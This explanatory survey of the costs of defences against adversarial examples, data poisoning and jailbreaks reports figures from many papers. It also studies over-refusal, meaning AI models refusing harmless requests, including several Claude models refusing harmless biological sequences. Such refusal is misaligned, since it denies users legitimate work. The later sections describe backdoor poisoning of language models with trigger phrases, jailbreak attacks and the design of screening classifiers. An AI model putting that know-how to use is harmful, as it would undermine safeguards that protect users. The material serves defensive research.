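DiffPure's results against ℓ2 attacks held up. At a budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% robust accuracy, close to the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported. This budget allows much smaller changes overall than 8/255 in ℓ∞, so DiffPure's noise may mask them more easily.

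Against ℓ∞ attacks, however, DiffPure is no longer competitive with adversarial training. The adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the earlier break-even table, with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, beats the purified network on both measures and takes a tiny fraction of the time per image. DiffPure breaks even with the standard network when attackers alter about 11% of inputs, compared with 3.4% for the adversarially trained network.

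### Refusing suspicious inputs

A system could also reject images that look attacked. This seems easier than classifying them correctly, since it only requires detecting that something is wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of the many detectors researchers had proposed and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

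*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a more general reason for doubt. It defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image instead of labeling it. A detector succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget ε. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

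Tramèr proved that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is equally robust at half the budget. Given an image that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the received one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

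Suppose the detector succeeds on the original image. The original lies within ε/2 of the received image, and the detector accepts it, so the search will find an accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 from the received image, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label, so the new classifier's answer is correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

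The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector for attacks of size ε if it rejects every image that lies within ε/2 of an image it labels differently. But this detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy equals the original classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A detector built from the leading CIFAR-10 model would resist attacks of up to 16/255 but classify at most 73.71% of clean images correctly.

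The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for all classifiers therefore applies to detectors too, at twice the budget. (Tramèr's paper puts it at half the budget, which appears to be a slip.)

### What the proof assumes about computation

The second step requires searching all the images within ε/2, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for a deep network, so the proof assumes unlimited computing power each time the classifier receives an image. It does not assume more training data or a longer training run, because the detector is unchanged. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust at ε/2.

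Tramèr doubts that this loophole matters much, though he admits the question is open. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation, and nobody had shown how to turn unlimited computation into a more robust classifier. Randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier thousands of times per image, suggests that extra computation during classification can help, at least with certified robustness.

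The result is most useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. In 12 cases, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

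Certified results, which no stronger attack can lower, fit the theory closely. A certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. Being allowed to refuse inputs thus seems to about double the perturbation size a model can withstand. This helps if a person can examine the refused images, but the gain is much smaller than early detector results suggested. The proof also requires a measure of distance under which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The theorem does not cover stickers and other patches, because their usual measure, the size of the altered area, lacks this property.

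### Asking a standard and a robust network together

A mixed classifier runs a standard network and a robust one on the same image and averages their class probabilities:

mixed = (1 − α) · standard + α · robust.

The robust network's weight α must be at least one half, or an attacker can change the combined prediction by fooling only the standard network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, explain why mixing the two networks can work better than a simple compromise. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The standard network can therefore correct the robust one's low-confidence mistakes on clean images without overriding its confident answers on attacked ones.

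The following invented example uses α = 0.6 and a photograph of a cat.

| Image | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Cat 100% | Dog 50%, cat 40% | Cat 64%, dog 30% |
| Attacked | Dog 100% | Cat 85%, dog 10% | Cat 51%, dog 46% |

If the robust network's correct answer leads the runner-up by at least (1 − α)/α for every allowed change, the attacker can't alter the mixture's answer, whatever the standard network does. Here the required lead is 67 percentage points, so under attack the mixture can misclassify images that the robust network still classifies correctly, but with a smaller lead.

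MixedNUTS reduces this loss by adjusting the networks' outputs before mixing them. It treats the standard network's top choice as 100% certain. It rescales the robust network's scores, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which widens the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Three numbers control this transformation, and a search on a laptop finds them and α within ten seconds. The search requires the results of an attack on the robust network first, which took about an hour for 1,000 CIFAR-100 images. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same research group, instead requires training a third network to help mix the outputs.

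The table gives RobustBench's figures at 8/255. The top row shows the robust network that MixedNUTS uses for each dataset.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 93.27% | 71.07% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |

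On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 7.9 points more clean accuracy than the robust network alone and 0.9 points less robust accuracy, so the robust network is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 90% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, where the robust network was already accurate, that threshold is about 59%. Adaptive smoothing is more accurate than MixedNUTS on clean CIFAR-100 images but less robust, so it is more accurate overall only when attackers alter fewer than about 41% of inputs.

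Some of the gain in clean accuracy comes from data, because the standard networks in MixedNUTS were trained on extra images. Network size seems to matter less. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network to match the size of a mixed classifier, and it did no better than the smaller one, though they suspect that the training schedule did not suit it.

Running two networks takes more memory and computation than running one. Bai and colleagues report that MixedNUTS needs as little as 25% more computation per image than a leading robust classifier. The increase is this small only when the robust network is much larger than the standard one, and two networks of equal size would double the computation. Even then, the method needs far less computation than purification.

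The developers of MixedNUTS measured its robustness with their own adaptive version of AutoAttack, which gave figures less than half a point below those from standard AutoAttack on both datasets. An independent attack might lower the figures further. But a collapse like DISCO's is unlikely, because the mixture's robustness comes from an adversarially trained network that researchers can attack in the usual way. Since the mixture needs this network, developers can avoid adversarial training only if someone else has already done it.

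### MeanSparse and the model underneath

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes much less computation to add to an adversarially trained network. Its authors reasoned that the most common values of a network's internal signals carry little information about the class, but attackers can still exploit them. The method passes the training images through the trained network once and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of related signals. It then replaces any signal within kσ of its channel's mean with that mean and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and k = 0.2, signals of 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2, while 2.3 stays the same.

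Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 model raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, apparently a new record, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.08 points.

Amini and colleagues added the operation after training because the gradient is zero wherever it replaces a signal with the mean, which would have blocked learning. This was a warning sign, because a zero gradient also blocks attackers who rely on the gradient. When testers worked around it, as the first section described, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model. The same thing happened with two other networks.

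| Network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse falls only slightly below the original models in two of the three cases, so it may do little harm. But nothing in these results suggests that it helps.

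SODEF, which adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network, showed the same pattern. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 64.20% under attacks transferred from the underlying network, compared with 66.56% for that network alone. Lee and Kim also found that a different version of SODEF reduced robust accuracy, from 53.69% to 49.28%. Transferring attacks from the original model is an easy way to test any add-on, and an add-on that fails this test may have made the model less robust.

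## What does protection against altered training data cost?

The defences described so far assume that the training data is sound and that an attacker can change only the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning needs different defences, and which ones can help depends on the attacker's goal.

An availability attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, for example by giving many training images the wrong labels. The 2025 NIST taxonomy notes that this can require altering a large share of the training data, and that developers can usually detect the attack because ordinary test scores drop.

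Targeted attacks, which affect only a few chosen inputs, and backdoors, which affect only inputs containing the attacker's pattern (the trigger), are harder to notice. Ordinary test sets contain few or none of these inputs, so a poisoned model can pass routine checks. An attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. In malware detection, for instance, an attacker can submit a file to a shared database and let antivirus software label it.

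### Filtering out suspicious examples

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. One early method trains the model with and without each example, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy. This takes many training runs, and it can miss targeted attacks and backdoors, which leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Later filters look for outliers or unusual clusters instead.

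Filters also discard clean data. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the clean images. It removes 450 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones, and 50 poisoned images remain.

*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a new filter, says such over-filtering is common in practice. It cites a comparison of five filtering criteria on CIFAR-10. None of the five isolated clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

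The effect on accuracy depends on which clean images the filter removes. In the earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, losing hard images lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models much more than losing easy ones did. A filter that flags unusual images probably removes more of the hard ones.

Other defences lose less data but need people to check a set of examples, which the defences then compare with the training data. According to *SAGE*, several need between 100 and 1,000 checked examples, and one, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training set by default, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. As that share falls towards 0.5%, De-Pois's accuracy drops from roughly 0.9 to 0.7.

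### Robust estimation

Another approach keeps suspicious examples but limits their influence. For example, the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. If an attacker changes the 2 to 1,000, the mean rises to 203.6, but the median rises only to 5. The attacker would have to change three of the five values to move the median as far as they liked.

On clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean to estimate the centre equally well. It also protects less well when each record contains many values. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, an attacker who poisons 5% of the records can shift a single median by about 0.07. With 3,072 values per record, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the same attacker can shift all the medians at once, by a total Euclidean distance of about 3.7.

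A trimmed loss applies a similar idea to training. At each step, the model learns only from the examples with the lowest loss, perhaps 90% of the total. Poisoned examples often have a high loss, but rare and difficult examples with correct labels do too, and the model may never learn from those. Differential privacy, covered in a later section, also limits the influence of each record.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

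None of these methods guarantees that a particular answer would have been the same without the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method that does:

1. Calculate a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values. Divide it by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all k models on each new input and choose the answer with the most votes.

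The number that assigns an example to a part has to depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead divided a list of examples into equal parts, one inserted example could push many others into different parts. Training also has to give the same model every time for the same data, so the developer fixes the order of the examples and the random seeds.

Adding or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer stays the same after any

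r ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2

additions or removals, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models give 35 votes to "cat" and 10 to "dog". The lead is 25, so "cat" still wins after any 12 changes. With 13, an attacker could shift the vote to 22 for "cat" and 23 for "dog". Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered image may be assigned to a different part of the training data. The guarantee therefore covers any alteration of up to six images.

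### Why smaller parts reduce accuracy

Even a unanimous vote of k models can tolerate only about k/2 changes, so a stronger guarantee requires splitting the training data into more parts, which leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives these results for the original method on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images whose correct classification no permitted change to the training data can alter.

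| Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified, 10 changes | Certified, 20 changes | Certified, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 1,000 | 56.15% | 70.15% | 46.44% | 19.36% | 0% |
| 250 | about 200 | 35.21% | 55.84% | 44.31% | 34.01% | 13.55% |

Using 250 parts lowers clean accuracy by 14 points and improves the guarantee only against larger attacks. At 10 changes, the guarantee is slightly worse because the weaker models give the same prediction less often. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi measured a clean accuracy of 44.52%.

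Even the vote of 50 models is almost 25 points less accurate than RobustBench's standard model, though part of that gap comes from a weaker network. For fewer than half of the inputs, the vote guarantees that changing 0.02% of the training set won't alter its answer. A targeted attack usually affects only a few inputs, while the vote lowers accuracy across all inputs, so this defence makes sense on CIFAR-10 only if those few errors would be extremely harmful.

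On easier tasks, the vote loses much less accuracy. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each. The vote had a clean accuracy of 95.85%, and its predictions for half of the test images could withstand 448 changes to the training data.

### Improving the vote

Wang, Levine and Feizi use each example in several models and keep the amount of data per model about the same. The models affected by one poisoned example may already disagree, so the attack often reduces the winning class's lead by less than the worst case allows. With 50 parts and 32 times as many models, certified accuracy at 10 changes to the training data rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

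*Run-Off Election* (2023) instead adds a second round, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. This uses information from models that voted for other classes in the first round. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.14 points without additional training, but clean accuracy fell slightly. With 250 parts, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for a version of Wang, Levine and Feizi's method.

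The paper also claims a gain of more than 27 points, but this comes from a single setting, where training 32 models per part instead of 16 raised certified accuracy at 20 changes from 27.47% to 47.61%. The same increase in models added only 0.4 points on a traffic sign dataset, so the larger figure needs independent confirmation.

### When the attacker can change only labels

If the images are trustworthy, every model can learn visual features from all of them without labels. Each model then needs only a small set of labels to connect these features to the classes. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's version of this method reached 89.02% clean accuracy, twice that of the general method, and predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. With 50 parts, clean accuracy was only 1.9 points higher, and predictions for half of the images could withstand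 only 25 changed labels.

Unlabelled data can help in other settings too. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers for items connected in a network. On Cora-ML, a standard dataset of this kind, splitting the labels into 100 parts lowered clean accuracy to just over 20%. Clean accuracy generally recovered to between 70% and 80% when each model also learned from its own predicted labels and those of the other models.

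Counting votes assumes that a single changed label can reverse a model's answer, which is too pessimistic for models trained on many examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can tolerate, then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. If 11 models vote 8 to 3, the attacker has to reverse three votes. If reversing each of those models takes 40 changed labels, the attack requires 120 changes instead of 3.

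With one type of model on CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image could withstand 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether developers need so many parts. But Levine and Feizi reached 392 with 1,000 parts and a different type of model. The new calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. It also works best with settings that reduce each label's influence, and those settings may lower clean accuracy.

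### Larger datasets

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the general method on 1.28 million ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Parts | Clean accuracy | Correct class among 100 guesses | Most changes a unanimous vote can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 97.03% | 0 |
| 3 | 35.92% | 92.70% | 1 |
| 16 | 18.29% | 83.17% | 7 or 8 |

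Splitting the data into three parts lowers clean accuracy by 16.6 points and protects against at most one added or removed image. The researchers also made the networks narrower as they added parts, but this explains little of the loss. A single network as narrow as those in a four-part vote scored 50.72% when trained on all the images, compared with 32.06% for the vote.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Training 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours, less than the 5.3 hours for one wide model, although classifying the 50,000 validation images with them took 119 seconds instead of 15.

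Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples that one model needs to be accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit, still unproved in general, on the poisoning that any defence can withstand. It argues that voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the models learn as efficiently as possible from limited data, so a better defence may not be able to improve much on voting.

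Voting often withstands more poisoning in practice than it can guarantee. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports a test of voting with 15 parts, which can guarantee an answer against at most seven changes. Attackers who poisoned up to 15% of the data succeeded on fewer than 1% of their targets, and overall accuracy was around 80%. With 40% of the data poisoned, they succeeded on 28% of their targets.

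### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A developer who downloads a trained model usually can't filter its training data, but can try to remove a backdoor in several ways. One is to continue training on clean examples until the trigger no longer works. Another is to delete the parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs, since the backdoor may depend on them. A third is to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost every image to the same class, and then train the model to classify images correctly even when the pattern is present.

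Each removal method can lower clean accuracy because it changes parameters that the model may also use for ordinary inputs. Training on only a few clean images can also make the model fit those images too closely. The drop in accuracy depends on the network, the trigger and the amount of clean data, so developers should measure clean accuracy before and after removal.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) shows that existing backdoor removal methods succeed more often when they have more data. Its method picks out the images in a poisoned training set that are probably clean and gives them to those removal methods. With the full poisoned set, 35 removals succeeded, about 50% more than when the same methods had only 5% of the training data, all of it clean. This count doesn't measure how much the removals reduced clean accuracy.

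Suppose removing a backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 2 points but raises accuracy on inputs with the trigger from 0% to 90%. Removal then improves overall accuracy if more than about 2.2% of inputs contain the trigger, according to the earlier break-even formula. Such inputs may be much rarer in practice, but removal may still be worthwhile because a single one could cause a system to unlock a door or approve a fraudulent payment.

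### Poisoning and filtering web-scale data

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which outsiders can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

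The attack was simple, and today's leading models are much larger, so the number may not apply exactly to other cases. But the researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly.

Voting would be a very demanding defence here. To guarantee that 250 added documents could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 500 models. If these models split the largest model's 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), each would learn from about 520 million. By the researchers' rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

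A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of clean documents would waste relatively little data, but it would have to catch most of the poisoned ones. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for an attack to succeed, the filter must catch at least 150 of 250, or at least 900 if the attacker adds 1,000.

Developers also filter training text to keep models from learning dangerous skills, so some loss of capability is intentional. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering suppressed the targeted knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Its tests included attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 305 million tokens of further training. However, legitimate users may need the same knowledge, for example in medical research.

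*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could teach the filtered-out material to a separate version of the model fairly efficiently, while an attacker would find this expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another option, which is to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can then remove those parameters from the public model and keep them in a version for trusted users.

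## Does protecting language models make them less useful?

A language model can fail in more ways than an image classifier. It can give a wrong answer, help someone make a weapon, or obey a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. It can also refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. Defences against the dangerous failures may increase over-refusal, weaken the model on ordinary tasks, or make its answers slower or more expensive, so clean accuracy measures only some of their drawbacks.

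Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images. PGD changes each pixel by a small step, but there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker who edits text has to replace whole words or characters. Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. One changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that even with a good language model, researchers can't be sure a replacement keeps the correct label unless people check it.

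### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the numbers that stand for the words. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change by any amount. FreeLB fine-tunes a model as follows:

1. Convert the text to embeddings and add a small random change δ.
2. Calculate the loss, and how both δ and the model's parameters affect it.
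3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within a limit.
4. Repeat the previous two steps a few times, then update the parameters once, using the average of all the parameter gradients.

Ordinary adversarial training discards the parameter gradients from the attack steps. FreeLB uses them, so the model learns from several altered versions of each text with about as much computation as one PGD attack.

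Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in image classifiers, but it raised the average scores of two language models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. BERT-base rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and the stronger RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8. The benefit may depend partly on having little training data. RoBERTa-large gained 3.6 points on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, but only 0.4 on a task with 393,000. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few images. Training set size doesn't fully explain the gains, though, since the improvement was only 0.7 points on a task with 3,700 examples.

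In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. Their method, ALUM, adds a penalty when a small change to the embeddings changes the model's predictions, much as TRADES does for images. They used it for the second half of BERT's pretraining. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the standard model scored 88.5 and the ALUM version 90.8. A standard model trained for about as long as the ALUM version scored 89.6, so nearly half the gain came from longer training.

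Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why text might behave differently from images. Their method learns from unlabelled data, which also helps robust image classifiers, and changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do. The size of the attack probably matters too. During pretraining, they let each embedding value change by at most 0.00001, which is almost certainly far too little to turn one word into another, so the method resembles the very mild adversarial training that also improved some image models.

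Liu and colleagues found improvements on several deliberately difficult test sets, but these were fixed collections of questions, so the attacker could not adapt to the defended model. They also cite a test in which a strong attack on text reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%.

Developers still use FreeLB occasionally. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, reports a score of 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a simpler penalty for inconsistent answers. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model because its repeated passes multiplied the training time.

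### Measuring over-refusal

FreeLB and ALUM protect models on tasks where each input has one correct answer. A chatbot's developer also has to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse. In an attack called a jailbreak, an attacker disguises a forbidden request so that the chatbot may answer it.

Over-refusal often happens because a model relies on superficial signs of danger. A model that has learned to avoid the word "kill" may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives safety-related keywords as an example of such signs, and notes that separate jailbreak detectors can make the same mistake.

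*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models with widely different rates almost never complied with harmful requests. This suggests that refusing more is not the only way for a model to become safer.

This is good evidence that some models refuse harmless requests for no benefit, but weaker evidence that safety does not reduce usefulness. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40. The models also come from different training programmes. As with image classifiers, a better programme can improve both measures at once, even if improving one measure in any given model still worsens the other.

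*BioFirewall* (2026) compares three Anthropic models on the specialised task of screening biological sequences for hazards. The table shows how often each model refused to engage with a sequence.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5's refusal rate was 31 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's on harmless sequences but only 6.4 points higher on toxins, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 had no over-refusal, but it also approved every toxin. The only sequence it rejected was a harmless one in which it wrongly flagged two valid letter codes as errors. An over-refusal rate therefore means little without the refusal rate for harmful requests.

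A refusal doesn't prove that a model detected the hazard. The model may refuse every request on the subject, so a biologist who needs sequences screened can't tell from a refusal whether they are hazardous.

### Training on harmful prompts and internal activations

The most direct way to make a chatbot resist jailbreaks is adversarial training on prompts. A search program or another language model rewrites a forbidden request until the chatbot complies. The developer then trains the chatbot to refuse the rewritten request and repeats the process with new attacks. This follows the same min-max idea as adversarial training on images, but the chatbot trains only against the kinds of rewriting the attacking program can find.

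If all the new training examples end in refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing anything that looks similar. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble the attacks, paired with helpful answers. They also add ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other skills. The model can fail on any of these groups separately, so a fair test needs to cover all three.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly thorough test of this kind. It uses six types of jailbreak, including three adaptive attacks that are optimised directly against each defended model. It also measures accuracy on six ordinary language tasks, the quality of longer conversations, and the share of 1,050 harmless requests that the model answers. Only 50 of those requests come from XSTest, a set designed to provoke over-refusal. If a model wrongly refuses 10% of such requests,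 the rate measured on 50 of them has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the test could miss a modest increase in over-refusal. The test detects refusals by looking for certain keywords, so it can also fail to flag a polite but useless reply.

Developers can also train on a model's activations, its internal signals. Activations vary continuously, as embeddings do, so developers can use gradients to find attacks instead of searching for words. They find a small change to the activations that makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, then train the model to refuse despite that change. One such change may mimic the effect of many differently worded prompts, though it may also produce internal states that no real prompt could cause. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) takes this approach with simulated activations of a jailbroken model.

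The same access can help reduce over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) adjusts how a model's middle layers represent requests. Its training data include 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the OR-Bench benchmark, as well as harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Training lasts at most 180 steps of 16 examples each, which is very little computation for a language model, and the trained model needs no extra computation to answer. However, one of the tests uses other requests from OR-Bench, so a good result on it might not apply to requests that real users write.

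The paper combines the results in a trade-off score that gives equal weight to safety failures and over-refusals. If every error counts the same, equal weights are right only when half of all requests are harmful. A public chatbot receives mostly harmless requests, but one harmful answer may matter far more than one refusal. The right weights depend on how common harmful requests are and how much each kind of error matters, as in the break-even calculations for image classifiers.

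### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer can leave the chatbot unchanged and put a separate classifier around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as producing dangerous chemicals on a large scale.
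2. A language model without safety training generated requests and answers for both lists.
3. They translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and had a language model invent new attacks based on known ones.
4. They trained one classifier to judge each request, and another to judge the answer as the chatbot writes it, so that the system can stop partway through.

The third step is adversarial training on prompts, applied to the classifier instead of the chatbot. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it the classifier could learn to block all chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, uses the same principle in its constitution, which protects legitimate uses such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion.

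Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a domain. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more requests than later ones. The researchers tested an improved version with automated attacks, and jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%. The improved version refused only an additional 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23.7%, but it did not face the 3,000-hour human test.

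By the earlier break-even formula, the improved version makes fewer errors overall if more than about 0.46% of requests are jailbreaks like those in the test. The threshold for the robust WideResNet-28-10 was at least 3.4%. The two threat models are too different for a close comparison, but the burden on harmless users is clearly much smaller here. The classifiers also don't alter the chatbot's parameters, so its answers to unblocked requests are as good as before.

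### Reducing the cost of screening

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes to this system. The first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but took 50% more computation, because the classifier that read the answers was now larger.

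They then added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the large classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, which checks only about 10% of traffic.

In the final version, the first check uses a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that runs on the chatbot's own activations. Because the chatbot has already computed these activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

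Two details of the probe's training limit false alarms. First, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd word doesn't trigger the alarm. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4. Second, Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. This helps with answers that begin harmlessly and become harmful later. The training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening too. With the weighting, the probe can still rate the opening as safe.

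The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
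| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% for the final system, close to 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead, or about 0.8%.

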